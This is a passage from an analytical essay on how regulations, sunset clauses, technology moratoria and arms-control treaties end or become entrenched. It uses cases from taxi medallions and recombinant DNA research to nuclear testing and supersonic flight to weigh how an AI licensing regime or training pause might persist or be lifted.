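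These explanations are plausible, but Yandle gave them after the repeals had happened. His list includes technology, population, prices, information and changes inside the agencies, which together could explain almost any repeal. If economists can explain both the survival and the repeal of a rule by pointing to whichever interests prevailed, their theory does little to predict which will happen. Yandle still thought full deregulation would be rare.

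Yandle also gave credit to people and ideas. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, worked to dismantle the controls that his agency existed to run, and Yandle thought officials like him made a very great difference. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which officials mainly protect their positions. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters play no part in Yandle's article. Angry voters can overturn an arrangement even when it suits every organised interest.

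John Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that governments can abandon most bad economic policies but that the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible. Airlines and trucking are large exceptions. Even taxi medallions proved less secure than they looked. Uber and similar companies got around the limit and medallion prices collapsed, although the medallion system remained in law. McKenzie (2017) thinks Tullock would have readily admitted that his trap does not apply to every market restriction or rule out reform.

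Some rules last because they still work. When Congress gave up control of air fares, it kept the safety certification of aircraft, which is still in force. Lobbying isn't needed to explain this, since badly built aircraft would still crash. A count of long-lived regulations would include both aircraft certification and limits on taxi medallions, so age alone is poor evidence that a rule is entrenched, meaning that something blocks its removal whatever its present merits. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says that Stigler overclaimed when he wrote as if industry normally ran regulation for its own benefit. A milder view is that a rule can protect the public and also protect large companies from small ones.

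### Licensing AI and stopping it

For AI, these mechanisms lead to nearly opposite predictions about a licensing regime and a full stop.

Under a licensing regime, a company needs an agency's permission to train or release a powerful model. Much of the cost of testing, security and paperwork doesn't depend on the company's size. If that fixed cost were $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 50%. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes this effect in American drug approval, where large firms cope with the requirements far better than small innovators. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed similar costs, many smaller banks left the business.

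The leading AI companies might therefore come to value a licence they had at first opposed. They would already have paid for compliance staff and secure buildings, and repeal would let in competitors who had never had to. Later shareholders, like later buyers of taxi medallions, would have paid a price that included the protection from competition. Auditing firms would depend on the required tests for income, and the agency's staff would depend on the regime for their careers. Campaigners who sincerely feared a catastrophe would supply the public argument for keeping it. Barnett gives a similar account of American nuclear power.

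But the companies would be defending the barrier to entry, and they would still want to build larger models, so they could support licensing in general while lobbying against any test that slowed them down. The regime might then last for decades while doing less and less for safety. That would disappoint its proposers and confirm their opponents' fear of a permanent bureaucracy, but it would not cause the permanent halt that Barnett worries about.

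A full stop on frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, would have much richer opponents. Investors have spent vast sums on data centres and chips, expecting training to continue. They are few and organised, and they would know from the first day how much the stop was costing them. Its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over the whole population and would be invisible if the stop worked. On Olson's reasoning, the strongest pressure would be to lift the stop early or prevent it altogether. Coate and Morris's mechanism would add to that pressure, because the money invested before the stop makes resuming worth more to the investors.

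Ending a pause early can be harmful, though the asymmetry argument might suggest otherwise. If investors got a pause lifted before anyone had learned anything, society would suffer the harms of the delay and still face the original danger.

The pressure to resume would probably weaken with time as chips aged, researchers took other jobs, and investors wrote off their losses and put new money elsewhere. If companies could keep selling their existing models, the one with the best model might even come to favor the stop, since no competitor could train a better one. Officials would still have more to fear from approving a disaster than from another year's delay. A full stop that survived its first few years could therefore become harder to end, as the companies most eager to resume lost interest and new groups adapted to life without larger models. How long that would take is a guess, and it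 would depend heavily on what companies could still do during the stop.

AI systems already in use would gain defenders in much the same way. A hospital that has reorganised its records around a model, or a company that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, has spent money it cannot recover and would have to spend more to go back. These users know they would lose if the system were withdrawn, and the developer can organise them. People who might be safer without the system are harder to identify, unless it has already caused an accident.

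## What statistical studies find about sunset clauses, repeal and agency closure

Political scientists, working mostly with American federal records, have found that agencies close fairly often and that Congress does undo its own laws. Both would be rare if restrictions created their own defenders as reliably as public-choice theory suggests. Elections seem to explain the timing better than evidence about whether a policy works.

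### How often agencies close

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, traced 175 organisations that existed inside the federal executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973. (Some later authors give 27 out of 421, because they also count organisations founded after 1923 that were still running in 1973.) This seemed to confirm the common belief that an agency, once founded, lasts more or less for ever.

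But Kaufman's method missed many closures, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither year's list. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed every agency in the federal government's official manual that began work between 1946 and 1997, except advisory, research and international bodies. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59 percent) had closed by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article prints 62. His records cover 6,550 years of agency life, so slightly under 4 percent of agencies closed in an average year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's 1923 group.

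Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it closes in a given year if it has survived until then. His coefficients convert into these ratios:

| Circumstance | Yearly risk of closure, relative to an otherwise similar agency |
|---|---|
| The agency was meant to be temporary | 3.7 times |
| The country is at war | 2.6 times |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 times |
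| The president's party differs from the founding president's | 1.7 times |
| A statute, not an executive order, created the agency | 0.5 times |

Agencies were most at risk of closure when one party had founded them while in full control of the government and the other party later took full control. An AI regulator that Congress created by statute would therefore be harder to remove than one that a president set up by order, but it would still be at risk if its supporters lost an election badly enough.

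An agency's rules can remain in force after it closes. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, did disappear. Congress refused to fund it in 1995, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. Each counts as one closure, so the 59 percent is not the share of restrictions that ended.

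Definitions also influence comparisons with business. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die and expected private firms to have the highest rate, but the American federal government did. The Cato Institute, which wants the government to close more agencies, says that about 10 percent of American business establishments close each year, well above the agency closure rate implied by Lewis's data. In a later review, Kuipers notes that researchers disagree about what counts as termination and that this affects their findings.

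Some evidence suggests that politicians learn about an agency before they close it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that a government needs time to find out whether an agency is failing, so the risk of closure should rise at first and then fall. In their data, the risk peaked about five years after an agency was created. They also found fewer closures when the deficit was high, which they had predicted because closing an agency costs money. But learning about an agency need not mean judging its performance. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, the risk of closure rose when new ministers arrived, while missing performance targets made no difference.

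### When Congress repeals a law

No official list of repeals exists, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, searched old newspapers and reference books for the important ones. Their full paper, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, covers 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. They used the same kind of survival model as Lewis and found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had just regained power after a long absence. A standard increase in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, but had no effect for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade.

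Laws passed for a war were often repealed soon after it ended, which counts against a strong form of the ratchet effect. Tax laws also had a high risk of repeal.

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* draws on a later book with Birkhead that classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years. Repeal bills were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or reauthorisations. Sponsors of a plain repeal have less to trade for votes, because it only restores the earlier policy, while a new law can include something for many different members. Ragusa and Birkhead also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they proved defective.

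If an AI pause followed the pattern of these repeals, ending it would take more than learning that the systems were safe, and the party that imposed it might first have to lose an election.

Other studies of laws and programmes also emphasise politics. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to end or lose funding as the party make-up of Congress diverged from what it was when the programme began. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argue that conditions when a law is passed matter too, including whether one party controlled the government and how far the House and Senate disagreed.

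A law's age also seems to matter. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), the risk that Congress repeals a landmark law rises for about ten years and then falls steadily. Ragusa attributes the fall to laws becoming entrenched as people come to depend on them. But the risk could fall with age even if no law became harder to repeal. Suppose half of a large group of laws are controversial, each with a 10 percent chance of repeal every year, and the other half are popular, each with a 1 percent chance. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After twenty years, most of the controversial laws have been repealed, and the average risk for the remaining laws is about 2.2 percent, although no law's own risk has changed. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a law's subject, but probably not for everything that makes a law popular.

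A count of formal repeals also misses much of what legislatures undo. In 2017, after about seven years of promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, Republicans left it in place but cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero. Before the 2025 Congress began, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large clean-energy subsidies, had a good chance of surviving because powerful companies and many Republican districts benefited from it. In July 2025 Congress kept the Act but ended several of its tax credits early, including the one for electric cars. Ragusa had noted that Congress can undo a law by amending it or cutting its funds. A legislature could likewise keep an AI pause in law but exempt most of the work it was meant to stop.

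Agency rules can be much easier to cancel. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a recent rule by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. As the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains, a new Congress can use it against an outgoing president's last rules without facing that president's veto. NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden's Agenda?* reports that Republicans overturned 16 rules this way early in Donald Trump's first term, although Congress had used the Act only once before. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. An AI restriction that an agency issued in a president's last months could therefore end within weeks and be very hard to restore.

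### Laws that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should normally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk, because they know little at the start and the end date makes them vote again after they have had time to learn. His argument resembles the case for quasi-option value, but it also accounts for legislators who would otherwise never return to the subject.

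Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen American states had one by the early 1980s. Texas has kept one of the most active systems, in which each agency has a closing date, usually twelve years ahead. Before that date, the agency writes a self-assessment, and the staff of a legislative commission investigate the agency and publish a report. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on whether to recommend keeping, changing, merging or closing the agency. Unless the legislature then passes a bill to keep the agency open, it closes, with up to a year to finish its work.

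Since 1977 Texas has closed roughly 40 agencies, less than one a year, and merged a somewhat larger number into other bodies. Reviews have changed agencies more often than they have ended them. The sunset deadline is also not always final. In 2019 the legislature failed to renew the board that licensed plumbers, and Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers from an earlier hurricane to keep it open until lawmakers met again.

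About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. The reviews these laws required took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Many of the reviews concerned small licensing boards whose members lobbied hard to keep them, as Stigler would have expected.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) includes one of the few statistical tests of sunset clauses themselves. It followed 63 federal organisations founded during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Eleven of the 63 had started with a fixed budget or an official end date, which the researchers treated as a sunset clause. These eleven lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the others, but the link between having such a clause and ending sooner was not statistically significant.

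That result rests on only eleven cases, so it is weak evidence that sunset clauses fail. In their simpler model, a sunset clause multiplies the yearly risk of closure by about 1.8, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 4.0, so the clause could have had no effect or quadrupled the risk. Lewis's estimate of 3.7 for temporary agencies lies inside that range, so the two studies are consistent. Still, an average life of more than twenty years shows that an official end date does not guarantee an early end.

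The eight organisations created to relieve poverty and unemployment lasted only 8.1 years on average. Boin and colleagues think they closed because the emergency had passed, and that sunset clauses had little to do with it. The fall in unemployment was easy to see, but the end of the danger from AI would probably be much harder to recognise.

### The weapons ban and the Patriot Act

In September 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on manufacturing many semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians. People could keep the ones they already owned. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to a bill, but then rejected the bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September. Since then, a new ban won only 40 votes in the Senate in 2013, and another passed the House by four votes in 2022 but got no further.

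The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave the government wider surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire after about four years, at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. Congress kept renewing these, once for only about two months. They lapsed for a day in June 2015, and the law that restored them also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the act passed, when the two chambers could not agree on a new version.

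Part of the difference is that agencies used the surveillance powers daily and could warn of what might happen if the powers lapsed. A legislator who let them expire risked blame for the next attack. The weapons ban had popular support, but its opponents were well organised and only had to prevent a vote. A temporary measure can also expire despite having many beneficiaries. The larger child tax credit that Congress introduced for 2021 reached most American families with children, but expired at the end of that year.

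In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to add end dates to existing energy rules made under a list of statutes. Each rule would lapse after a year unless the agency asked for public comments and decided that the rule was worth keeping. Agencies could extend a rule repeatedly, but for no more than five years at a time. The order could not end a rule by itself, because the agencies first had to write the dates into their regulations. American administrative law also normally requires an agency to give reasons for removing a particular rule, so letting dozens of unrelated rules lapse for one general reason would invite lawsuits.

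### An end date for an AI pause

None of these samples consists of technology bans, so their percentages cannot be used as forecasts for an AI pause. They do help show what a sunset date would change. Under the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement, 41 senators can keep a permanent pause in force by blocking repeal, but they can end a pause that has a sunset date by blocking renewal.

How much a sunset date shortens a pause depends on how likely renewal is. A two-year pause needs four renewals to last ten years. Its chance of lasting that long is 66 percent if each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, but only 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. This calculation treats the votes as independent, which real votes would not be, since a coalition that had renewed a pause once would probably find it easier to do so again.

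After a serious AI accident, legislators might renew a pause because they feared being blamed for the next one, as in the early votes on the Patriot Act. In quieter years, the pause would be more likely to expire, as the federal assault weapons ban did in 2004. Investors who wanted training to resume would only have to block renewal, rather than win a repeal vote. A sunset date therefore reduces the risk that a pause outlives its purpose, but it raises the risk that the pause ends before anyone has learned whether the systems are safe.

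Reinstating a pause would not undo what happened during the lapse. Americans bought millions of semi-automatic rifles after 2004, and under a new ban the government would have to exempt them, buy them back or confiscate them. If an AI pause lapsed for six months because two chambers could not agree on a bill, a company could use the gap to finish training a more powerful model and publish its weights.

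## Technology moratoria that ended and moratoria that did not

Scientists and governments have halted work on particular technologies several times since the 1950s. A few of these pauses ended as planned, one ended with a rapid series of nuclear explosions, and others became bans that lasted for decades. Barnett used several of them to argue that an AI pause might last much longer than its supporters intended, but some of his examples look different on closer examination.

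### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might become able to cause disease. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking for a moratorium. The moratorium was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. Everyone complied, although no law required it.

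The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. The moratorium had lasted seven months and ended as its proposers had said it would.

The rules that replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted longer. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how the agency loosened them. In 1978 it rewrote the guidelines, which had proved stricter than necessary, and added a procedure for further changes. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it at a public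 meeting, and the director then made the decision. The agency relaxed the rules twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used.

No legislature had to vote to relax the restrictions. Members of Congress introduced bills in the late 1970s, including one that would have banned all the research until a risk assessment was complete, but none reached the floor in 1977 or 1978. If Congress had written the restrictions into law, each relaxation might have needed another law.

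The pause was also easier to lift because the people who had asked for it wanted to do the experiments. David Baltimore, who had helped write Berg's letter, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 in 1982 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, a requirement that still applies. Even in these favourable conditions, Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining by 1979 that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

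### Virus research, paused and paused again

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers do them to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and critics fear that an altered strain could escape and cause one. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They ended it a year later.

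The US government began a second pause on 17 October 2014 by stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH said the pause would last until a broad review produced a new policy. A federal advisory board led the review, and the health department issued the policy on 19 December 2017. The same day, the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after 38 months.

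The pause had never been complete. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the NIH's director said the agency kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments during it. After the review, critics still doubted that the benefits of the work exceeded its dangers. The government ended the pause because it had a procedure for deciding which projects to fund, and it did not need proof that the research was safe.

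In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research, at least until officials had written another policy. They had 120 days to write it and took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then turned the suspension into a standing prohibition on federal funding. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

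Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that a project that might fall under the ban can receive funding after review by its institution, the government and an independent body. The policy replaces the framework under which gain-of-function research resumed in 2017.

The two federal pauses had almost the same condition for ending, a new policy. One policy let work resume and the other prohibited it, so naming the event that will end a pause does little to reassure researchers if that event could just as easily start a ban.

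### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no written agreement to stop and no inspectors. The United States at first committed to stop for one year. President Eisenhower extended this to the end of 1959, then said the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

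On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The halt had lasted 34 months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but took until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. The usual counts are:

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
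| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The bombs were also larger. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as the largest American test.

The Soviet figures fit fairly well with the idea that three years of postponed tests were carried out all at once, because the average for 1959 to 1962 was 34.5 tests a year, almost exactly the 1958 figure. The American figures fit less well. The average for the same four years was 26.5, far below the 77 of 1958, when the United States had hurried to finish its tests before the halt. The Berlin crisis would probably have raised the number of tests in 1961 even without the halt.

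Either the United States or the Soviet Union could end the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 at once, without anyone's consent. The Soviet Union gained an advantage by preparing in secret, since the United States needed months to assemble ships, aircraft and instruments for its own atmospheric tests. A 1963 treaty moved American, British and Soviet tests underground, where they continued for decades.

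### Germany's three months

The accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant began on 11 March 2011. Within four days, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and her government told the operators of the country's seven oldest reactors to shut them down while experts reviewed safety. An eighth reactor was already out of service.

Two commissions reported in May. The engineers on the Reactor Safety Commission found German plants better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission, with members from politics, churches and universities, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel followed the ethics commission's recommendation, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months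 late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Barnett presents this as a temporary pause that became entrenched, but the history before 2011 weakens the example. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to closing its reactors by roughly the early 2020s. In late 2010, Merkel's coalition extended their lives by an average of twelve years, against strong public opposition, and the moratorium suspended that extension a few months later. Parliament then returned to roughly the 2002 timetable. The pause gave an existing majority a chance to get what it already wanted, rather than creating that support itself.

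Germany's nuclear power companies were rich and organised, and they sued over the phase-out. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion, but the reactors still had to close. Parliament could repeal the phase-out with a single vote, but the operators have been dismantling the plants, so in most cases repeal would only allow someone to build new ones.

### American reactors and the regulator

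The United States never declared a moratorium on nuclear power, but only two reactors on which construction began after 1978 have produced commercial power, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s.

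Nuclear construction costs rose steeply before the industry stopped growing. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compiled these costs in 2010 prices, excluding interest. American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in the early 1970s and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Reactors unfinished at the time of the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000. Construction times grew from five or six years to more than ten.

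The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to tear out and redo finished work when requirements changed, and they paid interest on their loans during the delays. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs and attributed less of the increase to regulation. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as the supervision of labour. The cost of the reinforced building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. The two accounts overlap, because a rule that requires more inspections also requires more supervisors.

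Demand also mattered. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity use grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing became expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of those orders were in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident. The Vogtle reactors, which were licensed in 2012 under a simplified procedure, still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original $14 billion estimate.

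Regulation was probably a substantial cause of the decline, but these figures can't show how large its effect was. Lifting restrictions would not be enough to undo the decline. Congress simplified licensing in 1992 and passed another reform in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster decisions save money, but they don't bring back the suppliers and experienced construction crews that the industry lost when the orders stopped.

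### Fifty years without supersonic flights over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a citizens' league against the planned American supersonic airliner in 1967. Congress ended the project's funding in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973.

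The agency's reasons for the ban were partly temporary. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that in 1973 engineers could not monitor and control sonic booms well enough, and researchers had not found a level of exposure that the public would accept. The FAA said that future aircraft might fly without a boom reaching the ground, but it set no date or test for reconsidering the ban. In 1990 it proposed new take-off and landing noise rules for supersonic aircraft, then withdrew them four years later for more research.

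For decades, hardly anyone had a strong reason to press for repeal, because no American company made supersonic airliners and the Anglo-French Concorde flew mainly over oceans. Then start-up companies began designing new aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, and the agency missed it by more than half a year. A repeal bill passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026). The FAA published a proposal on 2 July and took comments until 17 August (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026). The ban was still in force in early October 2026.

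The FAA's proposal would replace the 1973 ban on supersonic speed with a limit on noise, which is closer to the harm that originally worried people. Aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the boom raised the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, according to Popular Science, or about 18 times the limit, so the proposal would not restore the situation before 1973.

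It is hard to say how long the ban outlasted its reasons. If quiet supersonic flight became practical only recently, the ban may have been justified for most of its 53 years. Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed repeal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The FAA could quantify only about $2.4 million in savings, all from paperwork, because it cannot count the benefits of an industry that barely exists.

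### What separates the cases

| Restraint | Who imposed it | Exit condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | A conference and methods of containment | Ended after 7 months; looser guidelines remain |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | US government | A new policy | Ended after 38 months; reviews followed |
| Virus research funding, 2025 | US president | A new policy | Became a standing prohibition in 2026 |
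| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments | None agreed | Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
| German reactors, 2011 | Federal government | A three-month period and safety review | Became a permanent phase-out |
| US reactors, from the 1970s | Regulators, in part | None | Rules eased; few new reactors |
| US supersonic flight, 1973 | FAA | None | In force for 53 years; repeal proposed |

The only two pauses that ended in an orderly way both had exit conditions, which suggests that these conditions help, but the German moratorium and the 2025 suspension had them too. The recombinant DNA moratorium differed because its exit condition was tied to a specific obstacle, the lack of containment methods, that researchers could remove themselves.

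The body that applies the condition matters as much, and so does the question it has to answer. NIH committees asked what precautions an experiment needed. Germany's engineers considered whether the reactors were safer than Fukushima, while its ethics commission considered whether the country should have reactors at all, and the government acted on the commission's answer. If an AI pause ended on the advice of a panel, the choice to ask it "Is this system safe enough to train?" or "Should anyone build such systems?" could determine the outcome in advance.

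Most of the cases fit the idea that moratoria end when organised groups want to resume. Biologists and weapons laboratories wanted to return to work. Supersonic flight had few advocates until companies formed to build the aircraft, and repeal was soon seriously debated. Germany is the exception. Its power companies had money, lawyers and strong reasons to resume, but they lost to an opposition that had been organising since the 1970s. This should lower confidence that AI investors could always get a full halt to development lifted. They might fail if much of the public opposed AI before the halt began.

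Short duration is a poor predictor of whether a moratorium will end, because a pause that ends early is short by definition. The intended length can be known in advance but gives little guidance. The German moratorium was meant to last three months and was never lifted, and the flu researchers' planned 60-day pause lasted a year.

Whether a moratorium lasted may have depended as much on the availability of substitutes as on any of these features. Germany and the United States could generate electricity in other ways, and passengers could cross America in slower aircraft, but biologists had no substitute for recombinant DNA. A pause on the most capable AI models might therefore be easier to keep in place if existing models met most commercial needs.

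### Two lessons from the same history

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that governments later wrote into law as indefinite bans. He counts the 2014 pause on virus research as quickly lifted, which was reasonable in 2023 but is less so after the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. He counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as one that became an indefinite ban because a treaty followed in 1963, but he leaves out its collapse in between, when the two main powers carried out 244 tests in two years. His other examples of indefinite bans, on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, support him better, although in many countries these bans rest on moral objections that safety research alone would not remove.

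His evidence is strongest for the claim that a restriction can last for decades without anyone choosing that length, and the supersonic ban is the clearest example he cites. His wide estimate of the chance of an indefinite AI pause does not follow from such examples, because they show only that some restrictions end and others do not.

Others in the same debate reply that societies often decline technologies. The American nuclear power industry stalled after 1978 while elections, economic growth and progress in other fields continued, although Americans that year might have expected that only war or dictatorship could stop a country from building reactors. Opposition has also prevented much research into artificially cooling the climate, and strict rules have made vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers rare. They argue that leading industries depend on a few places with unusual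 concentrations of skill and money. Work that regulators stop in one place often does not move elsewhere, on this view, so a long AI pause would not require a worldwide police state.

This answers Barnett's fear of tyranny, but it strengthens his claim that a pause could last. If ordinary institutions can hold back a technology for fifty years, they can also hold back a safe one. The reply also relies on examples of technologies that need large, visible sites or a government licence. Laboratories are easier to hide, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it. AI falls between these examples. The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide and chips from very few manufacturers, but copying a finished model needs neither.

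Seven cases can't settle which feature matters most. Commentators also chose these famous cases knowing how they had turned out, and a pause that ended quietly after a month is less likely to appear on anyone's list. The classifications can also change. In 2024 the virus research pause was an example of restraint that had ended, and the supersonic ban was an example of restraint that would not end. Within a year and a half, the research pause seemed to be returning and the supersonic ban seemed to be ending.

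The equipment for the forbidden work did not improve as fast as AI chips do in any of these cases. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion when a pause begins would cost about $60 million ten years later, before counting any improvement in methods. Those who wanted to resume AI development would therefore have more to gain each year, whereas the gain from resuming reactor construction in the United States shrank because reactors became more expensive over the decades in which utilities hardly built any.

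## How states leave arms-control and technology treaties

A government cannot release the other parties to a treaty from their promises, but it can usually leave the treaty itself. Most treaties have a withdrawal clause that sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. Arms-control treaties are the closest precedents for an international AI pause, because rival governments used them to give up weapons that each could build.

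### Notice, reasons and end dates

A government leaving a treaty sends written notice to the other parties, often through a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official records. The departing government remains bound until the notice period ends, so the others have time to bargain with it or prepare for its departure.

Most treaties let a party leave without giving a reason, but arms-control treaties usually don't. Their standard formula allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing government decides for itself whether this has happened, so in practice the formula mostly obliges it to publish an argument that other governments can dispute.

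| Treaty | Subject | Duration | Notice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | 3 months; extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | Unlimited | 6 months; extraordinary events |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Unlimited | 6 months; extraordinary events |
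| Open Skies, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over other members | Unlimited | 6 months; no reason |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Ban on anti-personnel landmines | Unlimited | 6 months, or longer in wartime; full explanation |
| New START, 2010 | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months; extraordinary events |

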